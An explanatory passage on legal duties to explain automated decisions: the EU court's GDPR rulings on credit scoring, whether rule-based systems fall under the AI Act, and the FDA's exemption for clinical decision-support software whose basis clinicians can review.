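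Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person subject to a fully automated decision with legal or similarly serious effects can obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what that means in February 2025, in a case where a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated the customer's finances as too weak. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the data, and that a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough. If the company claimed that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to give the information to the regulator or court, which would weigh the company's interests against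 the customer's.

The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. A search for the facts that would change the advice produces this information. A complete printout of a 5,000-rule trace could fail the test because it is too long to understand.

These provisions may still apply to a lender that has an officer sign each decision. In an earlier case, from December 2023, the same court held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A lender has little basis for arguing that the provisions do not apply if its officers approve whatever the system advises. The record of overrides would be useful evidence, since it shows whether officers ever disagree with the system.

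The EU's AI Act is less clear about hand-written rules. Its introductory text excludes systems based on rules that people alone have defined to carry out operations automatically, but includes systems that infer from encoded knowledge. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 give early expert systems for medical diagnosis as an example of AI, so MYCIN would count. Whether five loan rules count is harder to say, because people defined every rule, but an engine chains them to reach conclusions that nobody entered. The answer matters because the Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, with duties that take effect in stages, and gives people affected by decisions based on them a right to an explanation. A lender whose rules fall outside the Act must still comply with the GDPR, which applies whether or not the software counts as AI.

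Explanation has its most direct commercial value under American medical law. Under section 520 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, software that gives recommendations to health professionals is not a medical device if it meets four conditions. One is that the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation and so does not have to rely primarily on it. Another is that the software does not analyse medical images. Software that meets all four conditions avoids regulation as a device by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which can take a company months of work. The developers of two programs that give identical advice could therefore face very different costs if only one program shows the basis for its advice.

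The FDA's guidance on the exemption, revised in January 2026, recommends describing the program's logic and data in plain language. A rule base makes that description easier to write, but only for the parts of the advice that come from rules. In MYCIN, the final choice of drugs did not.
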